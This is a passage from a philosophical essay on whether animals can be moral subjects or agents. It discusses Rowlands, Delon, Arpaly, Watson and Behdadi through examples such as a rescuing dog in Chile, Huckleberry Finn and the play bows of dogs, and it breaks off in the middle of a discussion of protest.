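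People often don't reflect on their motives either. Someone who runs into a burning building to save a baby doesn't first consider whether she should endorse her wish to save it, and Rowlands thinks it would be a bad sign if she did. Defenders of the argument can reply that she could have reflected, whereas the dog could not. They say motives push an animal about like a cork on the sea because it lacks this ability, while a person can rise above her motives and decide which way to go.

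### Myshkin and Marlow

Rowlands challenges this picture by imagining a man he calls Myshkin, after the prince in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*. Myshkin is distressed when others suffer and tries to help them, and he is glad when they are happy, but he cannot ask whether he feels what he ought to feel. A Kantian would say that his motives only look moral. Rowlands therefore introduces Marlow, named after Joseph Conrad's narrator, who reflects on moral matters expertly and almost always reaches the right answer. Marlow considers each situation for himself and endorses what Myshkin feels and does. So Myshkin's feelings and actions really are right, and there are good reasons for them, although he couldn't say what those reasons are.

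The Kantian can still say that Myshkin gets things right by accident. Rowlands then supposes that a process hidden from Myshkin derives the correct response from the facts as reliably as Marlow does, while Myshkin is aware only of a feeling. The good reasons now explain his conduct. At this point, Rowlands thinks it unreasonable to deny that Myshkin is a moral subject, though of a different kind from Marlow.

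He supports this with a comparison to blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their field of vision, yet they guess the location of objects there better than chance. Rowlands imagines someone with a far more accurate version, who catches a baseball because he has a hunch that something is coming. Because light enters his eyes and his visual cortex processes it, it seems more natural to say that this is what seeing is like for him than that he can't see. Rowlands suggests that, similarly, Myshkin's way of being moral is to act on feelings he can't explain.

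Myshkin is a more impressive moral subject than any dog because he is right nearly all the time, about all sorts of things. A dog that rescues its companion may torment a rabbit later the same day. Rowlands could answer that a moral subject need only have moral motives sometimes, so a dog might qualify if it responded reliably to its companions' distress and to little else. That seems a fair reading of his definition, but it makes it fairly easy to count as a moral subject.

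Marlow can also explain himself to others, and some philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Wilfrid Sellars think that only those who take part in the practice of giving reasons can have reasons. Rowlands thinks this is circular. A practice consists of things people do on purpose, and purposes differ in what they are about, so a practice can't explain how mental states come to be about anything. If he is right, a dog that doesn't give reasons may still have them, even if dogs have no practices of their own. Behdadi thinks dogs do have such practices, in which they hold one another responsible.

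### Does scrutiny give control?

Rowlands's main objection is to the claim that we control our motives by scrutinizing them. Suppose he sees an unconscious dog in the road and feels inclined to help. On the standard view, he controls this inclination because he can ask himself whether to act on it. Rowlands argues in The Philosophers' Magazine that this gives him control only if he controls the answer. If influences he knows nothing about determine the answer, his judgment drives him to act just as a dog's inclination drives the dog. He could scrutinize the judgment too, but then he would need control over that scrutiny, and so on without end. In the book he uses the term "miracle-of-the-meta" for the mistaken assumption that thoughts about one's motives are somehow free of the problems that affect the motives themselves.

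He also appeals to situationist psychology, which holds that people's moral judgments vary with features of their surroundings that they barely notice. Marlow might judge his motives differently if he were a guard at the Abu Ghraib prison. But the regress doesn't depend on these findings. If Marlow's judgments came from a perfectly steady character, we could still ask what control he had over that character.

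The regress refutes the view that scrutiny alone is enough for control. Schrynemakers (2022) accepts this in *Animal Morality*, while rejecting much else in Rowlands. But Rowlands's opponents could make the weaker claim that scrutiny is one of several things control requires, just as a wheel is necessary but not sufficient for steering a car. Rowlands concedes that his argument is about whether reflection is sufficient for moral motivation. He thinks the reasons it isn't sufficient strongly suggest that it isn't necessary either, but his conclusion requires a stronger argument than this.

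The regress also assumes a very demanding standard of control, under which people control something only if they also control whatever they control it with. By that standard nobody controls a car, since nobody chose all the reflexes they drive with. In the everyday sense of control, someone who can ask "Should I do this?" has, unlike a dog, a chance to stop a bad impulse, even if she never chose the standards she judges it by.

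However, the everyday sense of control doesn't help Rowlands's opponents. If control means only being able to check an impulse, dogs have some of it. In *Moral Animals?*, a largely favorable review of the book, Hooley points out that Rowlands describes his own dog Hugo as holding back desires that conflict with concern for others. Perhaps nobody has the more demanding kind of control. A Kantian might do better to stop talking about control and say that morality simply *is* governing oneself by judgments about what one ought to do. Korsgaard comes close to this when she denies that the essence of morality lies in altruism. The regress doesn't refute the Kantian claim, but anyone who finds Myshkin's kindness morally good has a reason to doubt it.

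Schrynemakers proposes another way animals could have control. On this proposal, the dog in Chile had fear as a reason to stay away and concern as a reason to help, and it unconsciously selected between them, with nothing beforehand making its selection inevitable. This is much like the contra-causal freedom that Campbell thought people had and dogs lacked. If dogs have it too, Campbell can no longer say that people excuse the dog that stole the chops because it couldn't help it.

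Rowlands also has a reply that doesn't depend on the regress, which is to deny that "ought" always implies "can". Smokers who want to live a long time ought to quit, in the sense that it would be prudent, even if they can't. In the same way, he says, the dog ought to help its friend because helping is a good thing to do, whether or not the dog could do anything else. A critic may think that this "ought" is only an evaluation of the action, like Smart's "dispraise", and not a demand on the dog. Rowlands can agree, since he doesn't think anyone should make moral demands of dogs.

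### Why the dog is still not to blame

Rowlands doubts that scrutiny gives even people control, so he can't excuse the dog on the grounds that it lacks the control they have. He appeals to understanding instead. On his account, how far someone is a moral agent depends on how well she understands what she is doing, its likely consequences, and how to evaluate them. This builds on the common thought that it is wrong to blame people who didn't know what they were doing. Marlow knows that cruelty is wrong and why. The dog in Chile may have grasped that its companion was in trouble, but it couldn't have weighed the good of a rescue against the danger to drivers. If it had run away, people might reasonably have regretted its lack of concern, but they would have had no grounds for blaming it.

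Rowlands accepts that agency must come in degrees because understanding does. Delon quotes him as allowing that animals might be moral agents, but to such a small extent that anyone forced to say yes or no would almost certainly say no. In the podcast, he describes a spectrum: the better a creature understands what a situation requires, the more others can praise or blame it. Animals cluster toward the low end and normal adults toward the high end.

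Taken strictly, this concession means that a dog with a little understanding can deserve a little blame. Hooley takes Rowlands to require a certain level of understanding before anyone is responsible at all, which would spare the dog any blame. But such a threshold needs a justification, and Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, argues against having a threshold. Without one, an owner who insists that the dog "knew what it was doing" may be exaggerating rather than talking nonsense. Rowlands might accept this, because the blame could be too slight to justify even a cross word, and scolding the dog would still require another reason.

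Understanding may not be enough for responsibility, either. Hooley imagines an addict who knows exactly what she is doing and how bad the results will be, but has little power to stop. Many people would hesitate to call her responsible. Schrynemakers makes a similar point using Rowlands's own examples. If Marlow's assessments control him just as Myshkin's feelings control Myshkin, it is unclear why understanding should make Marlow responsible. The simplest fix is to require some everyday self-control as well as understanding. This would help explain why the addict may not be responsible, and the dog would still not be to blame because it lacks the understanding.

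Musschenga (2015), in *Moral Animals and Moral Responsibility*, offers a different reason for excusing animals. Much human kindness and rudeness is habitual, like the behavior of animals. People are still responsible for their habits because they can deliberately interrupt and change them. Animals can interrupt a habit, but not deliberately. On this view, reflection does matter to blame, which Rowlands could accept while still claiming that a being can have moral motives without reflection. Delon objects that acting for moral reasons may already be enough to make an animal responsible, which would be a bigger problem for Rowlands's view.

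If the dog in Chile doesn't deserve blame for its failures, it doesn't strictly deserve praise for the rescue, but Rowlands thinks it deserves respect. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast, he recalls running beside his wolf, which seemed to float over the ground while he thumped along like a "graceless ape". He felt it was good that the world contained a creature that could move like that, and he feels similarly about the dog on the highway. He adds that most of what people owe animals comes instead from the fact that animals are moral patients who can suffer.

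### Pigs on trial and the Bulger case

Some defenders of animal morality, such as David DeGrazia and Evelyn Pluhar, have gone further than Rowlands and described animals as moral agents. Rowlands argues that if they were, they would be responsible for what they did, and people could properly blame them. He points to the animal trials of medieval Europe. In 1379, for example, a court tried three pigs for killing a child. According to the podcast's hosts, it also condemned some 200 others as accomplices because they had squealed. Rowlands takes the general reluctance to bring such trials back as a sign that people don't believe animals are responsible for what they do.

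The trials are less decisive than Rowlands suggests. Even if a pig bears some blame, there are reasons not to try it, since it can't follow the evidence or instruct a lawyer, and hanging it is unlikely to deter other pigs. People don't try five-year-olds either, but many would say a five-year-old can be slightly to blame for hitting his sister. The trials do show that calling an animal a moral agent has consequences few people would fully accept. Rowlands avoids those consequences by using the word "subject" instead, and he can still credit the dog in Chile with a good motive.

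Rowlands's other, more troubling case is the murder of two-year-old James Bulger, for which an English court convicted Jon Venables and Robert Thompson in 1993. Both were ten when they killed him. Rowlands asks readers to suppose, as many theories of moral development suggest, that the boys were too young to be morally responsible. Someone who accepts this will not condemn the boys but can still condemn their motives. If a human being can have a morally bad motive without being responsible for it, those who think morality is mainly a matter of feeling should take seriously the idea that some animals can too.

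The law supports the distinction in one way. The Loughborough Research Blog notes that the age of criminal responsibility has been ten since 1963, while the European average is fourteen. Whether a court could have convicted the boys therefore depended on where they lived, but their motives for killing did not. The case is weaker evidence about dogs. A ten-year-old understands a great deal about pain, death and other people's grief, and anyone who calls the boys' motives evil may be relying on that understanding. A dog that kills a child has no comparable understanding. The example shows that a motive can be bad in someone who is not fully responsible, but not that it can be bad in an animal that understands almost nothing of what it has done.

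### What this means for a trained dog

To decide whether a wrongdoer is to blame, Schlick and Smart would ask whether correction could change its motives, while Rowlands would ask what it understood. On Rowlands's account, a dog can be easy to train and sometimes act out of real concern for others, yet understand too little to deserve blame. This resolves the puzzle of Campbell's dog. Punishment may well stop it from stealing chops, but that is irrelevant to whether it was to blame for the theft.

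Conversely, a clever adult may understand that fraud ruins people but be so set in his ways that no penalty will reform him. On the moral influence theory, there would be little point in calling him responsible. On Rowlands's account, he is responsible unless he has lost all control of himself. Many of the dead are also responsible on this account, because they understood what they were doing, even though nobody can now improve them.

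Training doesn't prevent a motive from being moral. Rowlands's conditions require that a reliable mechanism produce the animal's sensitivity, but they don't specify where the mechanism came from, and people acquire much of their own moral sensitivity through upbringing. Rowlands's dogs Nina and Tess put up with his small son, who crawled over them, kicked them and poked them in the eye. He calls this patience, though it might have been a habit that he or an earlier owner had trained into them. On his account, whether their motive was moral depends on what they were sensitive to when they kept still. They may have been responding to the boy if they took more care when he was hurt or frightened, but if they were gentle only when an adult was watching, they were responding to the adult.

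Skeptics raised a similar doubt about Binti Jua, a gorilla at Brookfield Zoo in Illinois. In 1996 a three-year-old boy fell about twenty feet into her enclosure and lay unconscious. She picked him up, cradled him and carried him to a door where keepers were waiting. The keepers had earlier used stuffed toys to teach her mothering skills, so perhaps she took the boy for another toy and did as she had been trained. According to Hooley, Rowlands replies that such explanations are sometimes compatible with the animal acting partly from a moral emotion. Binti Jua may have used what she learned in training because she was concerned for the boy. She also growled at other gorillas that came near, which is easier to explain if she was protecting him than if she was repeating a lesson.

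Correction might even make an animal a better moral subject. If an owner stops the game whenever the puppy yelps, an older dog may learn to notice yelps it used to ignore, and in time it may come to care that the puppy is hurt. Vargas, who counts a purely emotional response as tracking moral considerations, might have to say that this dog had become a little more responsible. Rowlands would say that its motives had improved but that it was no more to blame than before, unless the training had also taught it something about why hurting the puppy is wrong. In that case, by his account, the dog would deserve slightly more blame the next time it played too roughly.

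## The objection that acting for moral reasons already makes an animal responsible

If a dog stops playing roughly because it cares that a puppy is hurt, it seems to deserve some credit for stopping, or some blame if it carries on. Rowlands answers that the dog understands too little. Delon doubts that this is enough and poses a dilemma. On what Delon calls the liberal horn, some animals really do act for moral reasons, and so are responsible for what they do, at least to some extent. On the conservative horn, animals are not responsible, and so "acting for moral reasons" means less than it seems to when Rowlands says it of a dog. Either way, there may be no room for a moral subject that has moral motives but isn't responsible.

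Rowlands defended moral motives in animals by attacking the idea that a motive is moral only in someone who can scrutinize and control it. But many philosophers cite the lack of these same abilities when they deny that animals are responsible. If Rowlands drops these requirements for motives, he needs another reason to excuse the dog. He appeals to understanding, but Delon points out that Rowlands has no worked-out theory of responsibility to support this, and that on one prominent theory his moral subjects would be responsible.

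### Quality of will and Huckleberry Finn

On that theory, people are responsible for an action when it expresses the quality of their will, meaning their good will, ill will or indifference toward others. The idea goes back to Strawson. Having a foot stepped on hurts just as much if the other person lost his balance, but people resent it only if he meant to do it or didn't care.

Good will is a concern for what is good or right. Some people care about doing the right thing as such, so they ask what duty requires and then do it. Philosophers call this *de dicto* concern. Others have *de re* concern, which means they care about the things that in fact make an action right, such as a friend's freedom or a stranger's pain, whether or not they think of these as moral matters. Delon mainly uses the version of the theory in Nomy Arpaly's *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), which holds that praise depends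 on *de re* concern.

Her best-known example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that Jim is somebody's property, so he thinks that helping him is wrong and that he ought to turn him in. He is torn, but he helps anyway, because Jim is a friend and a person. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he acts for the reasons that make the act right, even though he doesn't believe it is right.

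The dog on the highway in Chile seems similar to Huck. On Rowlands's account, its concern tracks the badness of its companion's injury, even though it can't think "This is bad." So it has *de re* concern. If such concern is enough to make Huck praiseworthy, it seems to be enough for the dog too. The dog would then be responsible for the rescue, and another dog that saw its companion hurt and didn't care might be responsible for not caring.

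Delon mentions the philosopher Zoë Johnson King, who thinks that Huck does the right thing by accident, because he has no idea that he is performing an act of the right kind. On this view, an act has moral worth only if the agent does the right thing deliberately, so nothing an animal does has moral worth. Rowlands can't easily escape the dilemma by adopting this view, because he used the example of Myshkin to argue that someone who reliably responds to good reasons isn't right by accident, even if he doesn't know what the reasons are.

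### Whether animals can show good will

Arpaly herself doesn't think dogs are responsible, because she thinks they cannot perceive what matters morally. She likens expecting this of a dog to expecting an elephant to notice the factors that matter in a legal case, or a baseball player's reasons not to bunt. A dog presumably can't grasp or even track "such things as increasing utility, respecting persons, or even friendship". Her reason isn't that dogs can't reflect or choose their own motives, because she doesn't think responsibility requires this of people either. She allows that a dog may act for reasons to some extent, and that it sometimes comes close to responding to a moral one.

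This argument is convincing for some moral reasons, since a dog that leaves the chops alone is probably not respecting its master's property. It is less convincing for pain. Nobody needs the concept of utility to notice that someone is hurt, and Huck could probably not have explained what "respecting persons" means. Arpaly could reply that Huck's concern for Jim shows itself in many ways. He can see that a lie would protect Jim, or that a joke would hurt him. A dog that reacts only to yelps and whimpers would miss most of what a friend would notice. How well this reply works depends on how varied a dog's responses are.

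Others think some animals meet Arpaly's standard. According to Delon, Jennifer Burgis argued in a 2018 dissertation that they can understand morally relevant considerations in the *de re* sense. Delon illustrates the point with Grace, an elephant that tried to help a dying matriarch and became distressed when she couldn't. The matriarch belonged to another family, so Grace was probably not just protecting a relative. If the matriarch's distress moved Grace to help, she acted for the right reason.

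Ferrin, in *Nonhuman Animals Are Morally Responsible*, reviews research on the capacities people need to act morally and argues that some animals have them too, the most important being empathy. The primatologist Frans de Waal compares empathy to a Russian doll. The innermost layer is catching another animal's emotion. The next is concern that leads an animal to console another, and the outermost is the ability to take another's perspective and give the help it needs. Rodents have at least the innermost layer, and many primates have the next one too. Ferrin argues that empathy is enough for acting on moral reasons, so animals that have it can show good will.

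The innermost layer, catching another's distress, is doubtful evidence of good will, because the animal may only want to stop feeling distressed. Simoneau-Gilbert, who also thinks that some animals are responsible, argues that catching distress can acquaint an animal with the badness of suffering, but that to be responsible it must at least be able to recognize when someone is causing suffering on purpose. This requirement seems sensible, since a rat could be upset by another rat's squeals without connecting them to anything it had done.

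If animals can show good will, presumably they can also show ill will. Delon notes that writers on animal morality mostly discuss admirable behavior. But orcas torment baby seals, and chimpanzees sometimes brutally kill infants of their own species. Simoneau-Gilbert describes Susana Monsó's argument that some predators aren't moved by hunger alone, since they seem to enjoy the hunt and to prolong their prey's distress. An orca may not realize that the seal is suffering, in which case it isn't being cruel. But anyone who thinks Grace understood the matriarch's distress needs a reason to deny that the orca understands the seal's.

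### Ring's charge that Rowlands asks too much of agents

Ring (2014), in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, thinks Rowlands asks too little of moral subjects and too much of moral agents. In Ring's view, the subjects Rowlands describes respond to moral reasons without acting *for* them. Sweating in a hot room is a response to the heat, whereas opening a window because it is hot is acting for a reason. To act for a moral reason, an animal must be able to track that reason, and norms must apply to what it does. Rowlands would say that his subjects already meet both conditions, because their emotions track moral claims and others can assess those emotions as fitting or unfitting. Ring and Rowlands therefore disagree about whether the animal itself must have some grasp of the norm.

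Ring also argues that Rowlands confuses moral agency with moral autonomy, which is roughly the ability to govern oneself by one's own understanding of morality. Autonomy is an ideal that some people can aim at. Many people keep their promises without ever asking what makes promises binding, and others still blame them when they break one. Ring therefore bases responsibility on what an individual can understand and control, and on the social practices it takes part in. Some animals have practices with norms about harming others and sharing resources, and Ring thinks they can be moral agents within those practices.

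The charge is partly fair. Rowlands's full standard of moral understanding includes grasping the principles behind moral judgments, which few adults could explain. But he also says that understanding comes in degrees, so he doesn't have to deny that the unreflective promise-breaker is responsible. Ring's proposal is weak in a different way, because it depends on whether animals really have practices of this kind. Behdadi thinks dogs do, and gives their play as an example.

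### How far Huckleberry Finn helps the dog

Delon's argument depends on the quality-of-will theory, which Rowlands could simply reject. Rowlands has offered cases in which people seem to have morally good or bad motives without being responsible for acting on them, including that of James Bulger's young killers. In another, he imagines Hitler in a world where determinism is true and rules out responsibility. Rowlands thinks that even if people in that world might refuse to blame Hitler, it would be absurd to deny that his motives were morally evil. Delon replies that this doesn't show Hitler to be blameless. If Hitler's motives can be evil although he has no control over them, perhaps he can be blameworthy without control too. The quality-of-will theory would explain why he still seems to deserve blame.

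Rowlands could make a better reply by pointing out that Huck is wrong about whether he is doing right but understands almost everything else about the situation. He knows that Jim wants to be free, what will happen if Jim is caught, and that Jim trusts him. The dog in Chile may have known only that its companion was in trouble. Huck's case suggests that people can be responsible without having correct moral opinions, but not that they can be responsible while understanding very little, so Rowlands can praise Huck without holding the dog responsible.

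A defender of the quality-of-will theory could answer that understanding matters because it limits what an action can express. Someone who doesn't know what a promise is can't show contempt for one. A dog can't express contempt for its master's property, but it might express concern or indifference about pain that it can see. Simoneau-Gilbert takes roughly this view, using the philosopher David Shoemaker's distinction between three things that quality of will can mean: the quality of someone's judgment, of their character, or of their regard for others. Dogs and toddlers can't govern themselves by standards of judgment, so it makes no sense to blame them for negligence, since they would have to be able to foresee what might go wrong. But they can disregard another's feelings, and Simoneau-Gilbert thinks people could blame them for that.

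### Degrees of responsibility

One way to make the liberal horn easier to accept is to say that animals are responsible only to a small degree. Rowlands uses the example of Babe, a pig that steals turnips, to argue that if animals were moral agents, people should punish them, though less severely than they punish adults. Simoneau-Gilbert replies that a limited moral agent is responsible for fewer things, so it need not deserve a little blame for everything it does wrong. She borrows an example from the philosopher Paul Shapiro, who thinks a four-year-old can be responsible for hitting his sister but not for loudly pointing out a disabled person in the street, because he can't be expected to see how that might hurt. Similarly, Babe is probably not to blame for stealing the turnips, but might be to blame for biting someone when it wasn't defending itself.

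Campbell's dog would likewise not be to blame for the chops, but it might still be to blame for hurting a puppy. Vargas faced the same difficulty, and appealing to degrees doesn't remove it.

Delon also has a practical worry that people who came to think of dogs as slightly responsible might get more than slightly angry with them. People find it hard to keep their reactions in proportion, and already blame children and addicts more than they should. Delon also suspects that if an animal's responsibility is too small to matter, its moral motives must be shallower than they first appeared. That doesn't always follow, because a small child's wish to comfort his mother can be sincere even though he is hardly responsible for anything yet.

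### Praise without blame

Burgis thinks people can praise moral animals but not blame them. Some philosophers, including Susan Wolf, make a similar distinction for people. They argue that a person is to blame only if she could have done otherwise, but can deserve praise just for doing the right thing for the right reasons. A woman so kind that she couldn't have walked past an injured stranger still deserves praise for stopping. If animals can act for the right reasons but lack the control to do otherwise, they could deserve praise for good deeds but no blame for bad ones.

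Rowlands can't use this argument, because he doesn't think moral evaluation depends on control. Anyone who does use it must explain why Grace was free enough to earn praise for helping but wouldn't have been free enough to earn blame for walking away. Wolf would answer that praise doesn't require that kind of freedom, but many people who admire Grace probably imagine that she could have left.

Another argument is that mistaken praise does little harm, whereas mistaken blame can do a lot. Since it is hard to know what moves an animal, people should give it the benefit of the doubt. Delon accepts that this is a reason to be careful, but points out that it doesn't affect whether the animal deserves blame.

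### Norms that are not moral norms

Animals might also follow norms that aren't moral, as people often do. Someone who eats peas with a knife breaks a norm, and others may correct him, but he hasn't done anything immoral. There is evidence that chimpanzees internalize norms. Delon suggests that philosophers could call such animals "normative animals" instead of moral subjects, and admire how well they live up to their norms without calling it morality.

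We then need to say what makes a norm moral. Musschenga discusses a proposal by Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues, who are interested in how chimpanzees react when one of them attacks an infant. Bystanders may rush in simply because the infant is screaming, or they may be reacting to the mistreatment itself, perhaps with something like indignation. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues think that moral norms require shared indignation, where each individual is aware that others feel it too, and that only humans are capable of this. Musschenga is not convinced that sharing makes a norm moral. He seems to be right, since a person who is alone in objecting to cruelty is still making a moral objection.

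The word "normative" may suit animals' rules about who eats first. It fits less well when an animal responds to another's pain, because pain is central to human morality too. Refusing to call that response "moral" needs a justification beyond the wish to avoid calling animals responsible.

### Watson's two senses of responsibility

Delon comes to favor an approach based on the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between two kinds of responsibility. An act is *attributable* to someone if it reflects on her, for instance by showing that she is brave or mean. She is *accountable* for it if others may demand that she behave differently and hold it against her when she doesn't. A man who gives up painting because he is afraid of criticism shows a weakness of character, so his decision is attributable to him. But other people usually have no right to demand an explanation, so he isn't accountable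 to them for it.

If this applies to animals, the rescue in Chile would reflect well on the dog, and people could sincerely call it brave or loyal. If the dog had run away, they might have thought less of it, but they could not have demanded that it answer for its conduct.

Watson would disagree. He thinks this kind of appraisal concerns a person's purposes, cares and commitments, and makes sense only for someone with the moral capacity to adopt and pursue ends, which he denies animals have. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini likewise argue that a vicious dog isn't *morally* vicious, because it can't intend to hurt anyone or show a lack of moral concern.

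Delon answers that there is evidence of chimpanzees, orcas and bottlenose dolphins hurting one another on purpose. Fischer and Tognazzini's view also oddly implies that some psychopaths, who know what morality requires but aren't moved by it, are open to moral appraisal, while an animal moved by another's distress is not. Watson could still insist that a character consists of ends someone has adopted, and a dog has probably never adopted an end in his sense. But his list of what people appraise includes attachments, which people seldom adopt either. A woman's devotion to her brother reflects well on her even if she never chose it.

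Delon began the paper inclined to think that such distinctions were ad hoc, but came to accept them. Theorists of responsibility already use them to describe people, so applying them to dogs requires no new distinctions. Judging an animal's character also burdens it less than holding it accountable does, and carries less moral risk if the judgment is wrong.

This is a mild version of the liberal horn, since it makes animals responsible in one sense. It leaves Delon quite close to Rowlands, who thinks the dog in Chile deserves respect but that nobody should make moral demands of it. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call the dog "responsible" when people admire it for what it did. Whether people make moral demands of a dog matters more to Campbell's problem than whether they call it responsible, because what people find absurd is treating the dog as though it owed them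 an explanation for the chops.

### Punishing animals that do wrong

Calling animals moral agents in the full sense could have harsher consequences. Eli Shupe argues in *Punishing Moral Animals* that retributivists, who think wrongdoers deserve punishment whether or not it does any good, would then have reason to punish some animals. If a chimpanzee is a moral agent and kills an infant out of malice, it has done wrong, and on the retributivist view it deserves to be punished.

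A retributivist might reply that the chimpanzee deserves very little punishment, or that human beings have no right to punish it. He might also reply that punishment is meant to tell an offender that he did wrong, and a chimpanzee locked up for a killing last month wouldn't understand that. These replies could make punishment rare or pointless in practice. But if human beings have no right to punish the chimpanzee, it deserves a punishment that nobody may give it, which many people would find hard to believe. They could avoid this conclusion by denying that the chimpanzee is accountable, while still thinking that the killing was cruel.

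Schlick and Smart would not have this problem, because they think punishment has to do some good. But that requirement is the animal's only protection under their theory, which allows people to punish an animal that does not deserve it as long as the punishment improves its behavior.

Even without formal punishment, moral language can affect how people treat animals. Delon cites research by Jared Piazza, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin, who found that people give less moral standing to animals they see as harmful, regardless of how sentient or intelligent they are. Farmers already regard wolves and coyotes as a nuisance, and might treat them worse if they also thought them wicked. This is a reason to be careful with words like "cruel", though it is not evidence that wolves can't be cruel. Simoneau-Gilbert sees a risk on the other side, that people who think of animals only as moral patients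 may overlook some ways of wronging them, such as betraying a dog's expectation of kindness.

### Whether it makes sense to demand an answer from a dog

Watson's distinction is useful to a forward-looking theorist because a demand needs someone who can respond to it. Watson describes resentment and similar attitudes as "incipiently forms of communication". When someone asks a friend "How could you do that?", she wants him to explain himself, or to admit that he was wrong and try to do better. On Vargas's and Jefferson's theories, blame is justified partly because such demands make people more responsive to moral reasons. An owner can put the same question to a dog, but it can't explain or apologize, and it won't learn to. The demand therefore has no point, even if the owner's tone of voice keeps the dog away from the table.

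The owner can still judge the dog's character. She may rightly think one dog gentle and another spiteful. The judgment might help her decide which dog to leave with a visiting child, but it can be true without being useful. Delon notes a related difference between animals and people with addictions. The philosopher Hanna Pickard argues that treating people with addictions as responsible, without blaming them, helps them recover. Nobody has a similar reason to hold a dog responsible for the dog's benefit.

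Simoneau-Gilbert thinks people can have good forward-looking reasons to blame a dog. She compares dogs with toddlers, whom adults blame mainly to make them more attentive to other people's feelings. She argues that a dog that bites a member of its family out of ill will can perceive the suffering it caused and understand the family's anger as a demand to behave differently. She even suggests that once an adult dog has learned what people expect of it, they could also blame it for backward-looking reasons. She doesn't extend this to wolves or foxes, which have no such relationship with people and probably can't understand human anger as a demand.

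But she also says that people train dogs, whereas they give children a moral education, using moral concepts to explain why an action is wrong. That difference limits what an angry owner can be demanding, because a dog can't understand "Explain yourself", even if it can understand "Stop that".

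## The view that dogs hold one another responsible

Dogs may be able to explain themselves to one another, even though they can't explain themselves to an angry owner. In *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency*, Behdadi discusses an example from the ethologist Marc Bekoff and the philosopher Jessica Pierce, in which two dogs, Jethro and Zeke, are playing. Jethro bites Zeke too hard, and Zeke stops playing. Jethro then bows, crouching on his forelegs with his rump in the air, to show that he meant no harm. Behdadi reads this as Zeke objecting to the bite and Jethro answering him. If that is right, dogs do among themselves much of what people do when they hold one another responsible.

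### Practices instead of capacities

The dispute over Rowlands is mostly about what goes on inside an animal, such as whether it can scrutinize its motives or care about another's pain. Behdadi calls this the capacity-focused approach and proposes asking instead whether the animal takes part in a moral responsibility practice. This is a social practice in which members make demands, protest when someone violates them, and respond to each other's protests. On this view, anyone who takes part in such a practice is a moral agent. Behdadi's doctoral thesis, *Nonhuman Moral Agency* (2024), extends this view to artificial intelligence.

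The idea goes back to Strawson, and Behdadi also draws on later philosophers. Michael McKenna compares blame to a turn in a conversation, which the other person can continue with an excuse, a justification or an apology. Maureen Sie compares moral life to traffic, where people mostly follow the rules without paying attention and start asking for reasons when there is a collision.

People can hold one another responsible largely without words. Suppose a man in a cafeteria line shoves the woman in front of him. She says "ouch" and gives him a disapproving look. He looks surprised and lifts his open hands. Behdadi thinks she has asked for an explanation and he has given one.

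To take part in such a practice, an individual has to recognize and internalize norms, react when others break them, and respond intelligibly when others react to its own conduct. These are capacities too, so the two approaches differ less than they first appear to. But Behdadi looks for these capacities in how animals deal with one another, and doesn't require animals to reflect on their motives. Pointing out that dogs can't reflect on their motives therefore doesn't show that they lack the capacities Behdadi requires.

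### What dogs do when they play

A dog that wants to play usually bows to another dog. If the other dog is facing away, the first dog barks, bumps or paws to get its attention before bowing, and tries harder the less attentive the other dog is. After bowing, it often pauses, as if waiting for an answer. During the game the dogs growl, chase and bite. They bow more often when the play gets rougher, or when they do something another dog could easily mistake for a real attack.

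Stronger dogs also bite less hard than they could, and sometimes roll onto their backs and let a weaker dog have the advantage. Behdadi argues that a dog has reason to make itself vulnerable like this only if it expects its partner to follow certain rules. Bekoff and Pierce think the rules include asking first, being honest, and admitting mistakes. A dog breaks the honesty rule if it invites another to play and then attacks it or tries to mate with it. Other dogs tend to avoid repeat offenders or chase them off. They are more lenient with puppies, much as people are with small children. After a fight, the opponents may approach each other and make peaceful contact, and a third dog may go over to the victim as if to console it.

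These behaviors are more impressive together than alone. However, some of the descriptions assume the conclusion. Bekoff and Pierce write that Jethro "is apologizing and asking for forgiveness", but an observer could see only that Jethro bit, Zeke stopped, and Jethro bowed. Dogs also bow to start a game, so Jethro may just have wanted to start again.

Researchers could test this by comparing pauses after a hard bite with pauses after something harmless, such as a noise in the street. If dogs bow just as readily after both, the bow is probably an invitation. If the biter bows more often than its victim, and more often after hard bites than gentle ones, the bow looks more like an apology. The finding that dogs bow more when play gets rough gives Behdadi some support, but a dog can show that it is still playing without admitting that it did anything wrong.

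### How much the Function Argument adds

Behdadi expects critics to call these similarities superficial, and answers with the "Function Argument". Living in a group helps both people and social canids, such as wolves and dogs, find food and drive off rivals, but it also brings competition and conflict. Both have therefore developed practices whose function is to keep the peace and sustain cooperation. Behdadi argues that these practices also depend on the same abilities to recognize norms, internalize them, and communicate about breaches. The ancestors of dogs and humans separated almost 100 million years ago, so the argument relies on similar ways of life rather than close kinship.

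A shared function is weak evidence of shared abilities, though. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger "client" fish, but they prefer the clients' mucus, and eating it harms the clients. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026), male cleaners chase away females that do this. The chasing protects cooperation at least as clearly as anything dogs do, but few people would conclude that the male blames the female. Swarming Mormon crickets eat those that don't march with the rest, which presumably encourages marching. Some philosophers are willing to call even this a social norm, but it would be strange to say the crickets hold each other responsible.

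The argument therefore depends on the claim about abilities, and especially on whether dogs internalize the rules of play. Behdadi has a better argument that they do. If dogs kept the rules only because they feared retaliation, a large dog would have little reason to go easy on a small one. Yet play seldom turns into a real fight, even between dogs of very different sizes and ages. Behdadi concludes that a puppy may first learn the rules from the unpleasant results of breaking them, as a child does, but later follows them for their own sake.

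This makes fear an unlikely explanation, but a large dog may be gentle because it wants the game to go on, and a small dog that gets hurt stops playing. To rule this out, researchers would have to find out whether large dogs are still gentle when they could keep playing anyway, for instance when another playmate is waiting.

### Whether protest is a demand

When Zeke stops playing, he changes what Jethro does next, but that alone does not make his stopping a demand. A person may be angry at a jammed printer because it didn't do what she predicted, without thinking that it *ought* to have treated her better. Simoneau-Gilbert considers whether all animal anger might be like this, a reaction to a failed prediction or a frustrated goal.

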